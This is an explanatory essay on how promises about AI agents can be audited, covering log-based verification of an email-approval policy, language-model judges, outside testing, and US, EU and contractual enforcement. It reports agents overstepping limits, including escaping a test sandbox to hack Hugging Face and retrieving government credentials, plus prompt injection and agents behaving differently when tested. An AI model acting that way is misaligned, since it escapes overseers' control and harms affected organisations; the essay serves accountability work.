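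OpenAI's staff found the incident in the company's own records. An operator's log can be very good evidence when the operator reads it and reports what it finds, even to its own disadvantage. But the agency had no way to know in July that there was something to report, and OpenAI didn't send the email until four weeks after documenting the incident. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

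The first account was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of this. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated that finding on 18 September, while the agency was still checking its own logs against OpenAI's description. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government websites. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The earlier statement may have been an honest mistake by people who were still investigating, but the minister's office was misinformed for at least ten days because it relied on what OpenAI had found in its own records.

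In a contrasting case from the same year, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode and, according to Nolan (2026), confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Outsiders could find the posts and work out what had happened because a wiki saves every edit publicly by default. Few government portals could publish their access logs in the same way.

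In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen concludes from the Medicare case that governments need records they hold themselves. McMullen runs a company that sells control systems for agents, but the conclusion is sound, if incomplete. Services Australia had its own logs, but its staff began comparing them with the agent's actions only after OpenAI told them by email what to look for.

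## Comparing the promise with the record

Someone also has to define what counts as keeping a promise before anyone opens the logs. "A person approves every external email" isn't precise enough. After the complaint, the firm could say that press@example.net belongs to a partner and so isn't external, or that a click in a chat window is an approval. The recipient could dispute both claims, and the wording of the promise wouldn't show who was right.

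### Fixing the claim first

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts, before accepting a job a practitioner must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

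For the firm's sentence, Zhao fills in the four elements like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Every email with an attachment to an address outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
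| Records and writers | The agent log (the agent), the grant log (the authorization server) and the delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The delivery log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out. The grant log should hold a grant for each. |

The rewritten claim covers less than the original sentence. P-7 applies only to emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential report into the body of a message without violating P-7. Zhao points this out, but an operator that writes its own auditable version has a reason not to mention what it left out. Readers should therefore see both texts side by side. Zhao recommends that operators put a claim in this form before they publish it, and keep the completed worksheet with it.

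Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

With the four elements in place, an auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should hold it must be complete for the period.
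- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

Nian and colleagues use similar verdicts for a single action. A claim about a whole month is harder to support, because the auditor also has to know that every action was recorded.

### Five states of the evidence

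Zhao takes the March claim through five states of the evidence, with records constructed for teaching.

| State | Agent's side | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Settings only: the agent may email any domain, and an approval step is configured | No records supplied | No records supplied | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19 cites grant g-5531 | Alvarez approved g-5531 at 10:02:11 for this recipient and attachment | Delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash | This email complied |
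| C | Email tx-23, to press@example.net, has a chat confirmation and no grant | The log is complete and holds no grant for this email | Delivery, with a matching hash | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that links it to other logs | The log for that hour is lost | Records deliveries only, so it can't supply the grant | This email undecidable |
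| E | The signed log verifies and lists three emails | No grant matches the fourth email | Four emails from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

The settings in State A show a weakness, since the agent could email anyone even though its task involved only one outside lawyer. But the settings contain no emails, and a configured approval step may never have run.

In State B, three separately written records show the same recipient and attachment for one email, which is enough to settle that case. The March claim remains unconfirmed until the auditor has matched every other delivery too.

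State C is the email that started the dispute. The agent's entry shows that it sent the message, and the gateway confirms the delivery. P-7 requires a grant, but Alvarez's confirmation exists only in the agent's chat window. The server's log is complete and contains no grant, so there was none. The verdict shows only that the firm didn't get the approval its policy requires; Alvarez may have wanted the email to go out.

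State D also has no surviving record of a grant, but the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration and may have contained one. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a failure in itself and leave the verdict on the email open.

This is fair to an honest firm that had bad luck, but it rewards a dishonest firm for deleting the grant log for 6 March, which would turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. The firm could remove this incentive by stating in the promise that an email counts as unapproved if the firm can't produce the grant for it within, say, 30 days. Zhao leaves open for discussion whether a gap in a record should ever count as a violation.

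The verdict in State E is no harsher because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth email. That email has no grant either, so if the agent sent it, it contradicts the claim just as tx-23 does.

### One exception is enough

Suppose the gateway delivered 400 emails with attachments from the agent in March, and 399 of them have valid grants. The claim covers every such email, so the one without a valid grant disproves it. Zhao proves this, assuming accurate records and a complete grant log, because every history that fits such records includes an email sent without a grant.

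Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. The auditor has to rule out unrecorded emails, and the agent's log isn't enough for that because it can look the same whether or not the agent left something out. The auditor needs a delivery log from a system that every email must pass through, and then a grant for each of the 400 deliveries.

Auditors often test a sample instead, which Zhao does not discuss. If four of the 400 emails lacked grants, a random sample of 50 would miss all four 58% of the time. Sampling is largely unnecessary here because both logs have fixed fields and a computer can match all 400 entries almost instantly.

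The recipient of the stray email cannot prove alone that the firm broke its promise. The email's signature shows that it came from the firm's domain, but only the grant log can show that nobody approved it, and the firm decides who sees that log. Numbering the grants consecutively would help an auditor judge whether the log is complete.

### Approval of this email

P-7 requires the grant to name the recipient and the attachment because a vaguer approval would also cover emails that the person never considered. If Alvarez wants to send a summary to the outside lawyer, for example, the grant must name both the lawyer and the summary.

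| What the grant names | What else it would cover |
|---|---|
| Sending email | Any file, to anyone, while the grant is valid |
| Sending email to the lawyer | Any other file in the folder, to the lawyer |
| Sending the summary, with no recipient | The same summary, to press@example.net |
| The lawyer's address and the summary's hash | The same file to the lawyer again, unless the grant allows only one use |

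If a planted instruction made the agent send the summary to the press, the first and third grants would still match the delivery, and an auditor might conclude that Alvarez had approved the email. Zhao shows that no sound decision rule can return "supported" here, because records that omit the address look the same whether Alvarez approved the press address or only the lawyer's.

The hash ties the approval to the exact file. If the agent corrects a typo after Alvarez approves, the hash changes and the agent needs a new grant. That will annoy people, but without this rule the agent could replace the whole document after approval. P-7 also has a gap, since neither the recipient's address nor the attachment's hash prevents changes to the text of the email. A stricter policy would hash the entire message.

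P-7 allows batches, since one grant may list several documents for the same recipient. Zhao defends this, arguing that frequent requests may make people approve automatically, and that a batch can still be checked if the grant lists its contents.

### What kind of promise is it?

The four elements can be applied to real promises. AE Studio promises that agents it builds and deploys identify themselves as AI when asked directly. The policy text is public, and the company logs changes to it. The other elements are weaker:

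- **Scope.** AE Studio builds systems for clients, and the page doesn't list its agents. A person may talk to one under a client's brand without knowing who made it. It is also unclear whether "deploy" includes an agent that the client runs.
- **Records.** The page names none. Here, outsiders can make their own by asking an agent whether it is an AI and keeping the answer.
- **Decision rule.** "Are you a bot?" is surely a direct question, but "Who am I talking to?" may not be. Nor does the page say whether one evasive answer breaks the promise.

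AE Studio could fix most of this by publishing a list of its agents and a few example questions. An outsider could then test a sample of conversations. If an agent denied being an AI in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 would include at least one denial 95% of the time. Finding none in 300 would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, at least for questions like those tested. A single denial would contradict the promise, but the tester would need better proof than a screenshot, such as other people getting the same result.

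Other promises need very different evidence. It helps to sort them by what they are about.

| Subject of the promise | Example | Evidence that could reach it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | "A person approves every external email" | Logs, compared with records that the agent doesn't write; test conversations | Actions that left no independent record |
| Meaning | The agent does not mislead customers | Transcripts, read against written criteria by people or language models | Cases on which careful readers disagree |
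| Training | AE Studio won't fine-tune deployed products in ways that suppress "introspective or welfare-relevant signals" | Training data, internal instructions, and the model before and after | Whether the company disclosed everything |
| The institution's future choices | AE Studio won't silently walk back a commitment | Dated copies of the page and its changelog | Whatever hasn't happened yet |

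Some promises fall under two headings. AE Studio promises not to hide instructions for visiting agents on its website. This is partly about meaning, because someone has to decide whether a hidden line tells agents to prefer the company. But it is also easy to check, since anyone can compare each page's source with the text a human visitor sees.

The promise about training is the hardest for an outsider to check. An agent's action log starts only after training, when the agent begins work. If a product denies having inner states, the original model may have always done so, its vendor may have trained it to, or AE Studio may have. If the product is based on an open-weight model, someone with access to both versions could ask them the same questions. A large difference in their answers would be a reason to investigate, but training a model for customer service might reduce talk of inner states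 as a side effect, and it is unclear from the promise's wording whether side effects count.

An appointed auditor could do better by searching the training data for examples that reward such denials. This still depends on the company handing over all the data. If AE Studio had deposited a hash of each training set with an outside party when it used the set, the auditor could at least tell whether anyone had altered the data since.

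An institution can break an open-ended promise at any time, so the evidence that it has kept one is never complete. Promises with a deadline are easier to check. AE Studio promises to review its page at least once a year. If it logged every review in a changelog, even those that changed nothing, outsiders could at least check that a review was recorded. Its promise not to offer services designed to bypass other systems' safety measures is harder to check, because outsiders can read its public offers but not its private contracts, and a legitimate security test of a client's own model may use the same techniques as an attack.

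Conditions can also make a promise nearly impossible to contradict. AE Studio could refuse almost any request for its "continuity records" on grounds of technical feasibility, consent, privacy or law, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the refusal was wrong.

### Checking a trace against a card

For promises about single actions, software can do much of the comparison. Mnemom's Agent Alignment Protocol takes an agent's alignment card and a trace of one decision, and runs five checks:

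1. Is the action on the card's list of permitted actions?
2. If the card required the agent to refer the matter to someone, did it?
3. Are the values that the trace cites among those the card declares?
4. Is the action absent from the forbidden list?
5. How similar in meaning are the trace and the card, on a scale from 0 to 1?

If a trace passes the structural checks but scores below 0.50 for similarity, the software adds a warning. In Mnemom's example, the result is "Verified", with a similarity of 0.82.

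The software compares actions by name. A card may forbid `share_credentials`, but if the agent emails a password, the trace will probably record `send_email`, which is permitted. The check for referrals has a similar weakness. A firm's card might require approval for emails to outside addresses, but Mnemom's sample trace has no recipient field, only the agent's own statement about whether a referral was required. If the agent wrongly recorded that none was, a checker with only that trace would have no address to check the statement against.

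The similarity score is even easier to misread, because a score of 0.82 doesn't mean there is an 82% chance that the agent kept its promise. An email to the lawyer and the same email to the press differ only in the address, so their traces would probably get nearly identical scores. An operator could reasonably use a falling score as a quick sign that an agent's behaviour has changed, but not as evidence about any single email.

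Mnemom acknowledges that verification shows only that a trace is consistent with the declared card, not that the declared values were good or that the outcome helped anyone.

### Language models as judges

Zhao sets aside rules such as the one against misleading customers, because the structure of a log can't show whether an agent followed them. Many developers check these rules by using a language model as a judge, which reads the transcript, sometimes with the policy, and returns a verdict. Measurements from 2026 show that such judges can be very good or nearly useless.

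In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In some, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand, found 11 such changes, and judged 55 of the conversations fully correct. Im then gave the complete transcripts to several judges.

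| Judge | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| A simple rule, with no language model | 0 | 2 |

The smaller model approved polite conversations almost regardless of what the agent had done. Once the stronger model had the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

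The simple rule only compared whether the task called for a change with whether the database changed. The benchmark's answer key supplied the first part, which an operator would have to specify for each type of request. The rule also doesn't check the content of a change, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time. Still, an operator can often turn part of a vague promise into a rule like this, and should do so before using a language model.

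On the broader question of whether the agent had complied with the policy, none of the four main methods did better than answering "compliant" every time. That answer would have been right for an estimated 69% of conversations, while the methods scored between 60% and 67%. The two people agreed with each other on 65% of the conversations at first, and on 74% after they had clarified the criterion. So part of the problem lies in the policies, and wording that careful readers disagree about this often should be clarified before anyone looks for a better judge.

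Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found that a judge erred in the opposite direction when deciding whether a flight-booking agent had broken one of four rules, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one, so the rules were clear enough. The judge agreed with them on 39.6% of the cases. It reported violations in 77%, while the researchers found them in 20%, and all the breaches it reported of the confirmation rule were false alarms.

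Both judges were consistent. Im's main judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, and Mishra and colleagues' judge repeated more than 90% of its labels. A vendor that advertises its judge's consistency has therefore given little evidence that the judge is right.

Raw agreement can mislead as well. *AgentLTL* compares a formal check with a language model on 1,917 traces, where the question was whether the trace supported the agent's answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that the two agreed 77.6% of the time. But the formal check counted only 20.9% of answers as supported, and the judge only 6.4%. If each had given its verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

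0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754,

or 75.4% of the traces. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports much better results. Its GPT-5.5 judge agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. Agreement was probably this high largely because the decisions were items on a scoring sheet for 50 tasks. Similarly, the judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled when they had to track instructions through a long log.

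Narrow questions aren't enough, though, since Mishra and colleagues' judge also assessed one rule at a time. An operator that relies on a judge should test it against human labels for each rule and publish how often it misses breaches and raises false alarms.

It also helps if the judge must cite its evidence. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, uses ordinary code for rules that code can decide, and a language model for questions such as whether the agent promised a customer an outcome it couldn't guarantee. The model must cite an event in the trace for each finding. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates evidence that came from the agent from evidence that its tools returned, so an auditor can see when a finding depends only on what the agent said.

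The judge needs to see the relevant part of the log. Im also tested a language model that had to approve database changes before they happened. In one case, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool's output, but the software had cut the output off at character 800.

### Testing from outside

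Outsiders can test how an agent behaves in situations its logs don't cover, and testing gives them a record that the firm didn't write. For example, a consumer group could send the firm a document with a planted instruction telling the agent to forward it to an address the group controls. If the email arrived, the group could ask the firm to show that the agent had been granted permission to send it.

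Mishra and colleagues measured how much such tests find. They built a simulated flight-booking service whose agent had to follow 20 policies, and had language models play customers in 50 conversations. They then used fixed rules to count how many of the policies the agent broke at least once.

| Tester | Policies with a detected breach (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| A language model without special training | 7 |
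| The same model, shown examples of probing conversations | 9 |
| A smaller model trained to find breaches | 11 |
| A simulated customer who simply tried to complete a booking | 12 |

Fixed scripts did very badly unless their author knew in advance what would trigger each breach. More surprisingly, the ordinary customer did well, reaching the booking stage, where one more policy applied. In the trained testers' conversations, more than 90% of the agent's tool calls were flight searches, so several of the most serious rules went almost untested. Similarly, someone testing an email agent should make sure that some conversations end with the agent sending an email.

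A real outsider would have found fewer breaches, because the count included breaches in the agent's hidden tool calls. In one conversation, a customer asked for a flight without naming a departure airport. The agent asked for the airport, as it should, but also ran a search without it, which broke a rule about tool inputs. The customer would have seen only the question. Mishra and colleagues intend their method for operators, who have the full trace.

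Operators also publish their own test scores, which need to be compared with the score of a trivial method. Zhao gives an example from a benchmark for detecting agents with more permissions than they need. A set of rules based on security guidance scored 0.65 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.60 scored by flagging every agent.

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently while being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and a dishonest operator could similarly give known test accounts a stricter configuration. A language model might also detect a test on its own, from clues such as invented company names or a mailbox with no history. SwarmScore, a scheme proposed in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, rates agents partly on test sessions. The draft says its safety scores "predict, but do not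 guarantee" behaviour with real buyers.

Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using ordinary accounts and realistic tasks, and by not announcing the tests. An auditor with access to the logs can also compare tests with daily work. For example, the agent might have obtained a grant for all 100 test emails, while the grant log covers only 380 of 400 real deliveries, or 95%. An agent that obtained grants 95% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 100 tests. Either the tests were easier than the real work, or the agent or the firm treated them differently.

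## What happens when a promise is broken

Suppose an auditor confirms that the firm's agent emailed a client's document to press@example.net without the approval its policy requires. Zhao keeps such verdicts separate from legal responsibility, so the finding has no consequences for the firm unless someone acts on it, perhaps a regulator, a client, an insurer or another website. These parties need different kinds of evidence.

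### Broken promises as deception

The broadest rule in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement from 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out what makes a practice deceptive:

1. The business said, left out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
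2. Those consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC needs a copy of the promise, evidence of what really happened, and a reason to think customers cared. It doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. The firm's sentence about approval would probably matter to a client deciding whether to hand over confidential documents. That client has a stronger complaint than the person who reads the press mailbox, who is a useful witness but didn't give the firm anything because of that sentence.

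The FTC also chooses its cases, and one unapproved email among 400 is unlikely to interest it.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, so the main effect of a first case is an order that the company can be fined for violating. In the best-known case about broken published promises, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep their information private while repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

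Section 5 covers businesses that develop or deploy agents. It doesn't cover government agencies, and private individuals can't sue under it. Many states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used one of these state laws to sue OpenAI over its agents. In July, OpenAI agents under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

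According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI didn't follow its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks, and points out that, by the company's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

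No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

The case shows how much of the evidence an operator holds, even when a state is investigating it. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, about six weeks before he sued. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving the company's models. In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.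 The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

A lawsuit can uncover more than a subpoena. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate demand by 15 states that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Such a demand may help if the matter reaches court. An auditor who finds the grant log missing has to leave the question open, but a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, so it can often rule on incomplete records. In US federal courts, a judge can also tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were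 unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep them from the other side. The duty to keep records begins once a party should expect a lawsuit. If the client in the email case demands in writing on 7 March that the firm preserve its logs, the firm takes a much greater risk by deleting them on 8 March.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also asking for $2,500 per violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the total is $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted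 each person who received a misleading statement. With a million recipients, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although a court may impose much less.

OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida's Attorney General is suing under the state's deceptive-practices law and wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes advertisements that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections". It also cites outside studies of ChatGPT's answers. Florida could gather this evidence without OpenAI's logs because anyone can question a public chatbot, but outsiders can't see most of what happens in OpenAI's tests.

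### Laws that require a framework

Deception law applies to an operator only if it has made a statement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires some companies to make commitments.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, put it into practice and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

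A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a later legislative analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single violation costs little unless customers or investors also react.

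SB 53 doesn't apply to the firm in the email case. The law doesn't cover businesses that merely deploy an agent, and it is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with that rating, to protect against it acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards are needed only when a model can also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

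OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. This defence is weak because a company that can clarify a promise on the day it may be breaking it can escape most promises. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, so outsiders would have trouble proving its conclusion wrong even if everyone agreed on the wording.

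The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since. The title page of the November complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, but according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold. This is probably because a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The public can't demand to see the reports companies do file, because the Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

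Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes OpenAI's August 2026 proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for attempts to get around other organisations' security. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want this, since a rule that also binds its competitors doesn't put it at a disadvantage, but the proposal would close a gap in the law.

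Illinois's SB 315, which also applies to developers, provides for independent audits from 2028. An audit could address the main weakness of SB 53, under which outsiders mostly learn what a developer chooses to publish. How much it helps will depend on whether the auditor can see records the developer didn't select.

### Keeping logs in the European Union

The EU's AI Act instead regulates record-keeping. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and it requires providers (the Act's term for developers) and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If this applied to the 6 March email, the log would have to exist until at least 6 September, about three months longer than under the 90-day retention in Mnemom's example.

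It probably wouldn't apply, however, because the high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and deciding on credit, and an agent that summarises and emails documents usually falls outside it. EU legislators have also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company that ignores them after that could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

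| Law | Who it binds | Main duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Developers and deployers | Don't deceive consumers | Now |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Independent audits | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act, logging | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Make logging possible and keep the logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

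Of the four, only section 5 clearly covers the firm's email agent today. The firm could avoid that coverage by making no promise about approval.

### Contracts and the Legal Context Protocol

A client can get much more from a contract than from any of these laws. The contract can define "external email", specify who approves one, give the client's auditor access to the grant log, and treat any email without a logged grant as unapproved. It can also set in advance a reasonable sum that the firm owes for each unapproved email, so the client has to prove only that the breach happened and not how much it cost. The firm is usually liable even if its intentions were good.

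Clients should put the promise in the contract itself. Business contracts often state that the written document is the entire agreement, which can make a promise on the firm's website unenforceable as a term.

People with no negotiated contract sometimes win too, with simple evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds. The customer had a screenshot of the chat, and a court doesn't need cryptographic proof that a screenshot is genuine if the other side doesn't dispute it.

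The terms of a deal between two agents may be unclear. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that people doing business leave behind messages, drafts and contracts, while agents making millions of transactions a day may leave partial or conflicting records. The association launched the protocol in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a technology company. Its backers include Google and IBM, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

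Under the Legal Context Protocol, a seller puts a file named `legal-context.json` in its `/.well-known/` folder. At the first of four levels, the file only gives the address of the seller's terms, so that the buyer's agent can find and read them. In one example, a buyer instructs its agent to accept small transactions from any seller that has published terms in a readable format, under US, EU or UK law. If the agent makes a larger commitment, to spend a minimum amount each year, the seller wants a signed record of acceptance. At the fourth level, the buyer also requires an institution that can settle disputes.

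Level 4 of the Legal Context Protocol comes closest to checking conduct. It describes trusted software that compares what was promised with what was delivered, before or around the time of payment, and escrow arrangements that hold the money until conditions are met. These mechanisms suit cheap, frequent transactions, for which arbitration would cost more than the goods. But Level 4 is advisory and prescribes no specific enforcement method.

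The protocol addresses a real problem, though the association earns its income from arbitration. The protocol does little for someone who receives a stray email, because that person never made a transaction with the firm and so has no terms to enforce.

Two individual Internet-Drafts propose formats for disputes. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (IETF, 2025) was due to expire on 17 April 2026. *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* (Stone, 2026) covers disputes over cryptographically recorded transactions between agents, and leaves the transaction format to a companion draft. An arbitrator would still have to judge whether the record is complete.

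### Insurance

An insurer has a direct interest in how often an agent breaks its operator's promises, because the insurer pays for some of the resulting losses. It could demand complete logs before selling a policy, charge less for an agent with a good record, and refuse a claim if the operator had switched off the approval step.

The market for insuring AI agents is at an early stage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a firm's ordinary liability policy may not cover what its agent does. Some specialists do insure agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard. This gives operators a financial reason to accept an audit, but outsiders benefit only if they can see the results. Insurers also focus on insured losses,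 so they have little reason to prevent problems that lead to no claim, such as an embarrassing email.

### Refusing to deal with an agent

Browsers show that refusal can be a powerful way to enforce a rule. Since 2018, Chrome has required proof that all new website certificates were logged under Certificate Transparency. If the proof is missing, the visitor sees a warning page instead of the website. Safari introduced a similar rule in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025. Certificate authorities therefore can't sell unlogged certificates to ordinary websites, even if they object to logging.

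Browser makers can also reject a certificate authority altogether, without waiting for a court to rule. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of losing their trust in 2011. After further problems with Symantec's certificates, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop accepting them, and Symantec sold its certificate business the same year.

Websites block agents too, but for different reasons. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots because it believed Perplexity's crawlers were disguising themselves to get around blocks. Perplexity disputed this. Amazon sued Perplexity that November, claiming the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon while posing as an ordinary Chrome user. Both disputes were about identification and permission. No major website is known to refuse an agent because the operator can't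 show a record of the agent's conduct. Even the Legal Context Protocol only lets a buyer's agent insist that the seller publish terms, and doesn't show whether the seller keeps them.

The rule worked for certificates because nearly everyone visits websites through browsers made by a few companies, and because software can check the proof instantly. No comparable group controls agents' access to shops, and agents have no standard conduct record that a shop could request. If only one shop required such a record, it would lose honest agents' orders to its competitors.

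Email may be a better model for agents. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%. Senders who don't comply risk having their mail blocked or treated as spam. The complaint rate is a simple record of conduct that comes from recipients and doesn't require access to the sender's logs, though it can't detect a single leaked document.

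### Pledges without legal force

Some of the most prominent promises about AI are the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

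The 16 companies scored a little over 50% on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

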